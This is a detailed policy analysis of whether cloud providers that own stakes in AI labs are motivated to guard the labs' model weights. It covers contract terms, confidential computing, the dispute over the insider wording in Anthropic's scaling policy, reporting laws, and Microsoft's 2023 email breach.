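Those contracts have given Anthropic more bargaining power. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that the company has more room for error than smaller labs because it has deliberately spread its computing over several providers. The analyst also warns that contracted capacity doesn't necessarily have power and permits. Anthropic can offer its next expansion to whichever host agrees to better protection, even if it can't get out of the minimums.

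A lab can also press a host for better security in two ways without leaving. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays its hosts only as they deliver capacity. If a contract counted a machine as delivered only once it had the agreed protection, Anthropic could refuse to pay for an unprotected one. A lab could also keep its most capable model away from a host whose security it found lacking, and meet its minimum commitment there with less sensitive work.

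However, withholding a model may conflict with the lab's sales deals. FTC staff found in 2024 that at least one partnership required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so the lab couldn't release a new model itself before launching it there. A lab under such a term can't make a host wait for a model until the host improves its security. The term may have lapsed since then, but even without it, Anthropic would lose sales through the host's marketplace if it withheld a model.

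Using several clouds also increases the number of copies of the weights that need protecting. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, infers from the regions where customers can use Claude that its weights sit in a large number of ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. The post also expresses doubt that Anthropic can see the cameras there or has access logs that the host couldn't alter. Using several clouds gives Anthropic bargaining power, but if this outsider's inference is right, it also leaves Anthropic with far more data centers to inspect.

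A lab offers its cloud provider more than money. FTC staff quote one provider that credited its partner's name with attracting customers, and another that valued the partnership as a "crystal ball" showing what AI companies would need from data centers. Such benefits give a provider a reason to keep the lab content, whether or not the provider owns shares in it.

Much of the information staff described went from lab to host. One host saw its partner's weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One company called the engineers that partners place in each other's offices "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. This sharing may help the partnership, but it also means more of the host's employees know how the lab's systems work, which makes those employees more useful to a thief. To check a host's security, a lab would need information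 from the host about who entered a building and what they touched.

It is unclear whether a lab negotiates security with the same people who decide its funding. One host said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked. In a blog post about the study, FTC staff listed a question for future work: how do hosts share information between their investment, cloud and AI divisions? If the decisions are linked, a lab that still needs money may hesitate to complain about its host's poor security.

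### What the published contracts contain

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its first prospectus, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Rijo separately lists fourteen contracts, which cover such things as office leases, directors' pay and a chip lease, but none of them is for cloud services. Investors can therefore read many of the terms of Amazon's loans to Anthropic, but not its terms for guarding Anthropic's weights. For its redactions, Anthropic relied on a rule for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

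CoreWeave (2025) announced a deal with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. The companies' *Master Services Agreement*, which is public apart from some redactions, covers bare machines on which OpenAI installs and runs its own software.

| Subject | What the companies agreed | What they redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Division of duties | OpenAI secures its own software and data, except where CoreWeave's breach of the security standards causes the incident | |
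| Minimum standard | At least what CoreWeave does for its own and others' data, and no less than recognized industry standards | |
| Stricter protection | OpenAI may request it as a new feature and pay CoreWeave's cost plus a margin | |
| Testing | OpenAI may try to break into CoreWeave's systems, but must hand over the results | |
| Reporting an incident | OpenAI has at most 72 hours; CoreWeave must report "without undue delay" | CoreWeave's deadline |
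| Limit on damages | A general cap and a separate cap for security failures | Both amounts |

The clause on stricter protection is close to a written version of Coase's bargain. CoreWeave must provide the protection OpenAI asks for unless it is technically or commercially impracticable, and the two must first agree on the price in writing. If CoreWeave refuses and OpenAI disagrees, they must meet within 10 days to look for an alternative. The term "commercially impracticable" leaves CoreWeave some room to refuse. Still, OpenAI got a promise of extra security at a predictable price from a host with no known stake in it, which is evidence that such promises don't depend on ownership.

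The right to test matters because it reveals some of CoreWeave's effort. The contract also mentions parts of CoreWeave's systems that follow OpenAI's specifications, so OpenAI already sets some of the requirements. Other large customers seem to negotiate over security too. For example, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta includes an exhibit of security standards.

How much CoreWeave stands to lose might depend on the contract's limits on damages, which are more complicated. If CoreWeave breaches the security standards, damages are capped and OpenAI generally can't recover lost revenue. Neither limit applies if CoreWeave breaches its duty of confidentiality, which includes protecting OpenAI's confidential information from outsiders at least as carefully as it protects its own most important secrets. After a theft of weights, OpenAI would presumably argue that CoreWeave had breached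 this duty, and CoreWeave would argue that it had at most missed a security standard. The published wording seems to leave room for both arguments, and billions of dollars could depend on which one prevails. The cap also doesn't apply in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

CoreWeave, too, redacted the caps as not material to investors. A cap large enough to ruin the company would probably be material, so the amounts may be modest compared with what a theft would cost OpenAI, but this is a guess.

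Amazon's standard agreement for ordinary customers limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. If the same cap applied to Anthropic at its average minimum spending, it would be about $11 billion, a tenth of the shareholders' loss in the 10 percent example. Amazon would lose $16.1 billion on its shares in that example. A large stake could therefore give a host a stronger reason for care than its contract does, while a host with no stake has only its contract and reputation as incentives. Anthropic has probably negotiated different terms, and with a higher cap and no exclusion for lost profits, Amazon's liability under the contract could exceed its loss on the shares.

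### Confidential computing as a test case

Confidential computing is one example of a requirement subject to this kind of bargain. The lab encrypts its weights and keeps the key. Before releasing the key to a machine, the lab asks for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running and whether memory protection is on. If the lab accepts the attestation, the machine receives the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory, where the host's administrators shouldn't be able to read them.

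Attestation lets a lab check the host's promise that its staff won't look at the weights each time a machine starts, which the lab could hardly do otherwise. A lab can write such a promise into a contract and pay for it, so under the theory an equity stake should matter less here than it does for guarding doors. But the lab has to trust whoever made the chip and signs the attestation, which for Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPU chips is the host itself.

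The lab gains most, since bribing one administrator is no longer enough to steal the weights. The host also benefits because it has fewer employees to guard against, can more easily answer accusations after a theft, and can sell the same protection to banks and hospitals. But its engineers lose a convenient way to diagnose faults, because they can no longer inspect a customer's data in memory.

Who pays for protection depends on the type of cost. Chip designers spread the cost of new hardware over all their customers. The lab pays for lost speed because it rents machines by time. If the protected mode slowed everything by 5 percent (an illustrative figure), Anthropic would have to pay Amazon nearly $600 million more a year to do $11 billion worth of work. The cost of work that only one lab wants, such as adapting a host's own chip, is harder to divide. Anthropic already helps Amazon develop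 Trainium, so it can ask for protection before the design is final, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives Amazon some reason to agree without charging the full cost.

Because Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models, OpenAI can't reasonably insist that Microsoft as a company never have access to them. Confidential computing could still keep the weights from ordinary technicians, which would be worthwhile, but Microsoft would have to hold or share the keys for its own copies.

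Both labs have said they want the technology. In May 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for running models this way. Hosts have adopted it at different speeds. Microsoft began renting out machines with a confidential mode on Nvidia's H100 chips in September 2024, and Google has offered something similar. Amazon has relied more on its own Nitro system, which it designed to give its staff no way into a customer's running machine. In its public service terms, Amazon promises that employees have no technical means of reading customers' content there. This is a strong promise, but Amazon itself designs and operates the system.

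Offering the technology is easier than protecting a frontier model with it. Such a model runs across many chips, so the protection has to cover the connections between them as well as each chip. There is little public evidence that either lab serves its main models with this protection at all its hosts.

Physical access remains the weak point of confidential computing. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, and showed that an attacker could fake the proof that Nvidia's confidential mode was on. The attacker has to open the server to attach the device. A host's technicians open servers every day, so a lab that buys confidential computing still depends on how carefully the host chooses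 and watches them.

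## Who answers if weights are stolen from a host

Anthropic has made one public promise that bears directly on theft by a host. It is part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which the company set itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect against weight theft. In the version that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to make the models concerned "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees. The promise excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

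### The dispute over who counts as an insider

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company had probably broken this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might employ corporate espionage teams, and Claude's weights seem to sit in many of their ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to the cloud provider's business and reputation. He objected that Anthropic's practice didn't match what it had said, though he did not call the arrangement especially reckless.

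Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether that meant no host could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 change to the policy addressed the concern.

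That change was to a footnote about insiders. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now promised "robust controls" against basic insiders, meaning those with no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have persistent access to such systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision on its page of past versions. Eight days after the change, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard, so critics suspected that it had weakened the standard in order to meet it, though nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

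Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also told Habryka that the threat was out of scope. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would agree to such a theft at AI's level of capability at the time. At that level, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

Habryka objected that this defined "insider" far too broadly. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that people outside Anthropic would be a minority of those excluded, and doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorization didn't matter, because the policy referred to access to the machines.

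Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. This clarification changes who is covered:

| Person | If insiders are only Anthropic's staff | If they include anyone with access to the machines | If they include only people authorized to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
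| Anthropic researcher who works with the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Host's technician who services the machines | Promise applies | Out of scope | Promise applies |
| Host's executive who orders a theft | Promise applies | Out of scope | Promise applies, unless the executive has authorization |

Habryka held the first reading, and Karnofsky's clarification amounts to the third, which requires Anthropic to be well protected against most of the hosts' staff. Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic is, but that the judgment wasn't his and he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

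The policy's wording mostly favors Habryka. Its footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still explains the change by referring to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Karnofsky found some support in a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which counts vendors and repair workers with regular access as insiders. Another participant searched RAND's 2024 report on securing weights and found that "insider" almost always meant employees, though one phrase seemed to allow for others.

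The security company NCC Group reviewed Amazon's Nitro system and found no gap in the claim that it keeps Amazon's staff out of customers' machines. This is good evidence that a single dishonest administrator couldn't steal the weights. It is weaker evidence against Habryka's concern, that the host itself might decide to steal them, because Amazon could in principle change the system. Habryka also noted that Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing recommends protections that most data centers don't yet have.

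Anthropic's stated reason for the change suggests why the two sides were arguing about different things. The company wrote the ASL-3 standard mainly to stop people with little training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It argued that this would require many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to give them that access than a theft. If Google secretly took Claude's weights, it would be very unlikely to give them to terrorists. Such a theft could cost Anthropic's owners a great deal but cause little of the harm to others that the policy is meant to prevent.

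### What Anthropic has promised since

Habryka preferred that Anthropic explicitly exempt the major cloud providers from its promise. Failing that, he suggested replacing "insider" with another word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but did not resolve the ambiguity. In a Risk Report that month, Anthropic still aimed to protect weights against "corporate espionage actors". It still excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as before, and did not specify whether a host's staff could be insiders. According to Faisal, the August 2026 report also left sophisticated insiders out of scope.

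The February report describes ten notable security controls, most of which govern Anthropic's own people, devices and accounts. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, staff log in with hardware keys, and people with special privileges in the cloud must log in again every hour. Limits on how fast data can leave would also slow a thief who got in through the host. None of the ten specifically covers the host's technicians or executives, although Anthropic says it considered the threats of physical attacks and cloud compromise, and it redacted part of the description.

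The 2025 policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The July 2026 version has no such clause. An Anthropic official must still review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic also promises to follow the practices it describes in its Risk Reports or to report any differences. This makes the company answerable for what it describes, but it has described little about its hosts.

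Outsiders have limited ways to check. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to meet contractual obligations to third parties, which could include hosts. An external reviewer would see nearly everything, but the policy requires a full external review only when the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The trust that chooses most of Anthropic's board can also request a review. The policy's channel for reporting violations is for Anthropic's staff, so an Amazon technician who noticed a problem would have to report it another way.

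In its July policy, Anthropic recommends that AI that can automate research have security strong enough to stop leading states. But it adds that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to defend their weights against one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models, so such a regime could cover them and eventually make them less of a concern as hosts. No such regime exists yet, and it would address the danger to the public more than the commercial loss to Anthropic.

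Anthropic is also taking over some of the work that hosts now do. In October 2026 it added goals for data center physical security and platform security to its safety roadmap, because it is building its own data centers and renting more bare machines. It aims to complete most of a wider list of improvements by July 2027. In a data center that Anthropic runs itself, the dispute over whether the host's staff are insiders would largely disappear, but construction crews and maintenance contractors would still need watching.

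### Would a stake stop a host from taking the weights?

There is no public evidence that any host has tried to take a lab's weights. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50 percent that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of it, and about 6 percent that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. These are one person's guesses, but even a small probability matters if the loss could be tens of billions of dollars.

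A host that takes the weights might improve its own models, and a stake in the lab offsets part of that gain. Let G be the gain to the host's own business, D the damage to the lab's value, α the host's stake, q the chance that someone finds out, and P what discovery would cost the host. On purely financial grounds, the theft pays if:

G > αD + qP

The stake matters only through αD, and for Google α is just 13.4 percent. If Google used the weights mainly to learn how Claude works, Gemini might improve without taking many of Claude's customers. D would then be small, and the stake would offset almost none of the gain.

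In a Twitter exchange, Habryka imagined that at least 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights would make Microsoft at least 10 percent more likely to have it, and that the chance of discovery was below 10 percent. If the second figure means percentage points and all three are treated as exact, the theft would add 3 percent to Microsoft's value on average, before any losses from discovery. It would be profitable unless discovery cost the company more than 30 percent of its value.

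The table shows how much a stake would change this result for a host in the same position, assuming that the theft would cut Anthropic's value by a tenth and, as before, that each host is worth $3 trillion.

| Host | Stake as a share of the host's value | Average gain after the loss on the stake | Discovery must cost more than this to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0% | 3.0% | 30% of the host's value |
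| Stake like Google's | 4.9% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Stake like Amazon's, counting its notes | 9.6% | 2.0% | 20% |

A stake helps here, but better detection helps much more. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent instead of 10, a host with no stake would be deterred by any penalty above 6 percent of its value. A lab worried about its hosts would therefore gain more from access logs that the host can't alter than from selling the host more shares.

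Executives are also unlikely to treat a crime as an ordinary investment. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison for individuals. A company can be fined up to three times the value of the secret, including the research costs the company avoided, and the victim can also sue. Owning shares is no defense, since a shareholder has no right to take a company's secrets. Habryka accepted that an attempt was unlikely, but pointed out that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain.

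On the other hand, the stake would influence the people who decide whether the company steals the weights. Such a theft, unlike routine security work, would need senior executives, who see both the investment and the AI business. The stake would not influence an employee who steals for a bribe.

Two hosts don't fit this pattern. Microsoft has little reason to steal OpenAI's weights because it already has a license to use them, which reduces the motive more than its shares do. SpaceX has owned the lab xAI since February 2026, and xAI's Grok competes with Claude. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic to protect, so the only deterrents would be the risk of discovery, the penalties and the loss of a very large customer.

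### Whom the rules bind

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI. The versions published in 2025 are each about its own company's models. Amazon's covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", and Google's matches levels of security to the capabilities of Google's models. It is less clear how Microsoft's framework applies to OpenAI's models, which Microsoft builds into its products.

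The form of these documents helps explain the gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organization that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting a model's development as an element these policies share. A host can't promise to halt development of a model that another company is training. But it could promise to guard a customer's model as well as it would guard an equally dangerous one of its own, and none of the three frameworks seems to contain that promise. In principle, Google could guard Gemini's weights more strictly than Claude's in the same data center. Its general promises to cloud customers still apply, but they don't become stricter as a customer's model becomes more dangerous.

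The main AI laws also address developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework for their own frontier models, including how they secure unreleased weights. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to set out how it would comply. Anthropic's framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to incidents.

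Owning a stake in a lab does not make a host subject to SB 53 for the lab's models. The law adds together the revenue of companies under common control, but Amazon and Google don't control Anthropic. Google has to follow the law for Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft have to follow it for any of their own models that are large enough, but none of them has to for the Claude weights it stores. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, but those duties were mostly about identifying customers and being able to shut down customers' models, not about protecting weights from theft.

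The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. The provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, so Anthropic is the provider of Claude, even where Amazon owns the infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, each only for the models it provides. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Microsoft would generally become the provider of a model it built by modifying one of OpenAI's if the changes used more than a third of the original training computation.

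Suppose a thief copied Claude's weights from an Amazon data center. The duties to report it would fall roughly as follows:

| Rule | What Anthropic would have to do | What Amazon would have to do as host |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Tell the state within 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | Tell the EU's AI Office within 5 days of learning of it | Nothing |
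| NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive | Unclear | Give an early warning within 24 hours, if the incident was significant for its European services |
| US disclosure rule for listed companies | Tell investors within four business days of judging it material | The same, if it was material to Amazon |

Under SB 53, a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone generally doesn't have to be reported. A stricter proposal from Anthropic in June 2026 would count the copying itself as a critical incident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model apparently more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it. If a foreign government stole such a model and used it quietly, California might never have to be told.

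NIS2 requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, whoever owns the data, but it treats a frontier model much like any other customer's files. The US disclosure rule is the only one of the four under which ownership could change the host's duty. A theft that sharply cut Anthropic's share price could be material to Amazon because of Amazon's stake, even if its cloud business lost no customers. SpaceX would have to judge the same theft by the effect on its own business.

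The penalties are also small compared with the possible losses. Under SB 53, a company that breaks the commitments in its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider much more, up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the example in which a theft cuts Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, its shareholders lose about $110 billion. SB 53 matters more because it makes a lab's promises enforceable. If it had been in force in November 2025, and Anthropic's framework under it had contained the disputed wording, California's attorney general could have taken up Habryka's complaint.

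US regulators have also started with the labs. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed sending demands to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The known subpoenas went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and whether any of the people at other companies work for a host is not public.

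The commission could use the same power against a host. It is examining unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can deceive customers by promising security it doesn't provide. In 2025 the commission settled such a case with the web-hosting company GoDaddy. Amazon's promise about its staff and Nitro machines is specific, which makes it easier to enforce than a general assurance. A lab's promise to be "highly protected" against most attackers is much harder to test.

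### What ownership adds to the confusion

Most of these gaps would exist even if no host owned shares in a lab. It is just as unclear, for example, whether SpaceX's technicians count as insiders under Anthropic's policy. SB 53 would still make the lab responsible for reporting. If several hosts held the same weights, investigators might still be unable to tell which copy the thief took. These problems come from renting computers, and a hospital that keeps its records in another company's cloud has milder versions of them.

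A stake in a lab gives a host a reason to prevent theft of the weights, but its effect is more distinctive after a theft, when it may also give the host a reason to hide it. Part of the loss may depend on whether anyone finds out. If news of a theft would cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, Amazon would protect $28.9 billion of its wealth, counting its notes, by keeping the theft secret. A host without shares might also want to hide a theft to protect its reputation, but it would have no investment to protect.

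Amazon would still have good reason to tell Anthropic privately, because a lab that knows about a theft can limit the damage. But the two companies would then share an interest in hiding the theft from everyone else, including the public and other labs. Duties to report a theft to outsiders therefore matter more when the host is an investor, but the duties in California and under the EU code depend on the lab to make the report.

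A stake also complicates the lab's claim for damages. Amazon would recover a small part of any payment to Anthropic through the value of its shares. Anthropic's need for Amazon's goodwill probably matters more, because Anthropic might accept a low settlement to keep the rest of Amazon's promised funding and its computing capacity. Anthropic would need that capacity even if Amazon owned no shares, so only part of this pressure comes from the investment.

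The IPO has created a counterweight, because Anthropic's public shareholders would gain from a large payment by Amazon and most have much less to lose from a dispute with it. They could in principle sue on the company's behalf if its directors demanded too little from Amazon, but such suits are hard to win, and shareholders would first have to learn where the theft happened.

Owning a stake in a lab can also disqualify a host from reviewing it. Under the July 2026 policy, an organization that reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Amazon and Google therefore can't serve as independent reviewers, though they know more than almost anyone about the data centers where Claude runs. The rule is sensible, since neither company would be neutral about the security of its own data centers. But an outside reviewer would need the hosts' cooperation to examine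 that security, and the policy doesn't require the hosts to cooperate.

Microsoft's position with OpenAI is harder to define because it holds shares, runs data centers and has a license to use the models. If a thief took a copy that Microsoft was running for OpenAI, Microsoft would have failed as a supplier. If the thief took a copy used in Microsoft's own products, Microsoft would have lost a copy it was licensed to use, and its duties would depend on the license. The two copies could be identical and stored in the same building. Selling its shares would not remove this difficulty, because Microsoft would still have the license.

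## What the record of hosts and investors shows

There seem to be no public figures on what any host spends to protect a particular lab's weights, so the evidence on whether a stake makes a host more careful is indirect. In the best-documented case, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and took email, not model weights. Microsoft was then OpenAI's main investor and main host.

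### How the intruders got in

The US homeland security secretary asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to investigate. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

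The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make tokens in other people's names. This key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys that year after a large outage linked to replacing keys by hand, and it had no alarm to warn staff about old ones. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

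A similar failure could put weights at risk. A lab usually decides which employees may open the weights, but the host may run the system that checks who is logging in. If a thief can forge the host's login tokens, the lab's rules offer much less protection. The security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could sign tokens for many kinds of applications besides email. There is no public sign that anyone used the key to reach a lab's files.

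The Review Board called the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft didn't notice the intrusion until a customer reported it. In 2021 it had let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its corporate network. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, because it didn't have the necessary logs.

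Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, so it already had a financial interest in the lab when it made its 2021 mistakes. That interest did not make Microsoft careful everywhere. But the case is a weak test of whether a host guards weights better when it owns part of the lab. A stake should matter most for the machines that hold the weights, and Microsoft may have protected those much better than its consumer login system. The stake was also worth far less then than it is now, and nobody knows what Microsoft would have done without it.

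The case also bears on the worry that ownership confuses who demands security, who pays for it and who answers for its failure. The State Department, an ordinary customer, had paid for a premium license that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its staff had written an alert to search that log. The alert helped reveal the intrusion, and State contacted Microsoft the day it went off. State behaved as a demanding customer should, but customers without the license couldn't see the log, and the Review Board thought cloud companies should stop charging extra for such records.

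Microsoft was slower to explain the failure accurately. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the group had obtained the key. It realized soon afterwards that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Review Board. A host may therefore be slow to correct the record after a breach even when the victim, like the State Department, is not a company it has invested in.

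### What made Microsoft change

Microsoft then made large changes to its security. Smith (2024), the company's president, told Congress in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* that the effort involved the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that fiscal year and planned to add 800 in the next. It was also moving its signing keys into specialized hardware and appointing deputy security chiefs to oversee its engineering teams.

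The Review Board recommended that cloud companies give customers a free record of all access to their business data, including access by the cloud company itself. This could be especially useful to a lab, which could use the record to check on its host's staff, though the lab would have to trust the host not to alter it. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative actions aligned to CSRB* (2024) sets a goal of keeping all security logs for at least two years and making six months of "appropriate logs" available to customers.

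The order of events gives some idea of who pushed for the changes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | The US government announces the review |
| November 2023 | Microsoft launches its Secure Future Initiative |
| January 2024 | Microsoft discloses a separate intrusion by Russian intelligence and expands the initiative |
| March 2024 | The Review Board completes its report and urges Microsoft to hold its leaders accountable |
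| May 2024 | Microsoft promises to tie part of its leaders' pay to security |
| June 2024 | Microsoft's directors approve the new pay rule, the day before Smith testifies |

Attacks and government pressure seem to have driven most of this. Microsoft's May announcement, *Security above all else* (2024), cites the Review Board's recommendations and the lessons of the Russian intrusion. Before Congress, Smith also cited the company's own assessment of its shortcomings after the Chinese intrusion, and didn't mention OpenAI. But he had an obvious reason to credit the government there, and OpenAI could have pressed Microsoft in private. The government is also a Microsoft customer, so political pressure is hard to separate from the fear of losing business.

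The size of the effort also suggests that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was not the main reason for it. At an illustrative $200,000 per engineer, a year of work by 34,000 engineers would cost $6.8 billion. If a theft cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft's stake, worth $135 billion in October 2025, would lose $13.5 billion. Even if the work eliminated a 20 percent yearly chance of such a theft, it would save Microsoft an average of only $2.7 billion a year on the stake. The engineers were protecting the whole company, and OpenAI's weights were at most a small part of the reason.

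The pay rule affects executives much more directly than the stake does. Since July 2024, a third of the individual part of each top executive's bonus has depended on cybersecurity, and an outside party gives an independent assessment. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), operational performance, which seems to correspond to the individual part, determined 30 percent of the chief executive's cash bonus and 50 percent of other top executives' bonuses. At least 70 percent of their target pay was in shares, so security determined at most about 3 percent of the chief executive's target pay and 5 percent of the others'.

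These small percentages can still amount to large sums. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reported that chief executive Satya Nadella's 2026 pay package was $90.6 million. If the same rules applied, up to about $2.7 million of it depended on security. By contrast, if a theft cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, an executive with $100 million of Microsoft shares would lose about $450,000. Lowering the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points would therefore be worth only $22,500 a year to that executive.

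The two incentives reward different things. The bonus depends on Microsoft's overall security, so the executive could earn it without doing anything extra for OpenAI. Security also competes with other goals. Constantin reported that weaker Xbox revenue helped lower Nadella's 2026 bonus. Still, a host can tie its leaders' pay directly to security, whether or not it owns part of a lab.

Microsoft has kept security as a priority, at least in its public statements. Its *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists security first among three core priorities, ahead of quality and AI innovation.

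### Comparing hosts with and without stakes

The Review Board's inquiry also allows a rough comparison of four hosts. After hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its login system to rely as far as possible on passes that it records in a database, so it can recognize any it never issued. Amazon uses signing keys that each work only for a particular kind of request. Oracle gives each customer its own pair of keys, so a stolen key can't open every customer's accounts. The Review Board judged that protections like these would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion.

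Owning part of a lab doesn't seem to make a host more careful in general. Microsoft, which has such a stake, did worst in this comparison, while Oracle did better without any known stake in a frontier lab. Google's changes began long before it invested in Anthropic, and the serious attack it suffered seems to explain its precautions much better than ownership does.

Login systems are only one part of protecting weights. The table lists an unranked selection of other measures that the hosts have described or agreed to.

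| Host | Known stake in a lab it hosts | Examples of relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Large in Anthropic, small in OpenAI | Nitro machines designed to keep its own staff out; narrow signing keys |
| Google | Large in Anthropic | Confidential computing; a login system rebuilt after the 2009 attack |
| Microsoft | Large in OpenAI, very small in Anthropic | Confidential computing; the reforms that followed the 2023 intrusion |
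| Oracle | None | A separate pair of login keys for each customer |
| CoreWeave | None | A contract that lets OpenAI test its systems and buy stricter protection at cost plus a margin |
| SpaceX | None | A 2025 framework from its lab xAI that aims to protect Grok's weights from thieves without state backing |

Few of these measures are specific to customers' weights. Amazon's and Microsoft's systems protect a bank's data in much the same way as a lab's, and xAI wrote its framework for its own model, before it became part of SpaceX. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI comes closest to a promise made for a particular lab. But CoreWeave may look more accommodating than Amazon only because that contract is public and Anthropic's cloud contracts are not.

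The hosts differ in too many ways besides their equity stakes for a clean comparison. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the large stakes, but they also have far more security staff than CoreWeave, and more banks and government agencies among their customers. Microsoft designed its consumer login system more than 20 years ago, whereas CoreWeave is a young company that rents OpenAI bare machines and leaves much of the software to OpenAI. SpaceX has only recently begun renting computers to other labs. If Amazon guards weights better than SpaceX does, any of these differences could be the reason.

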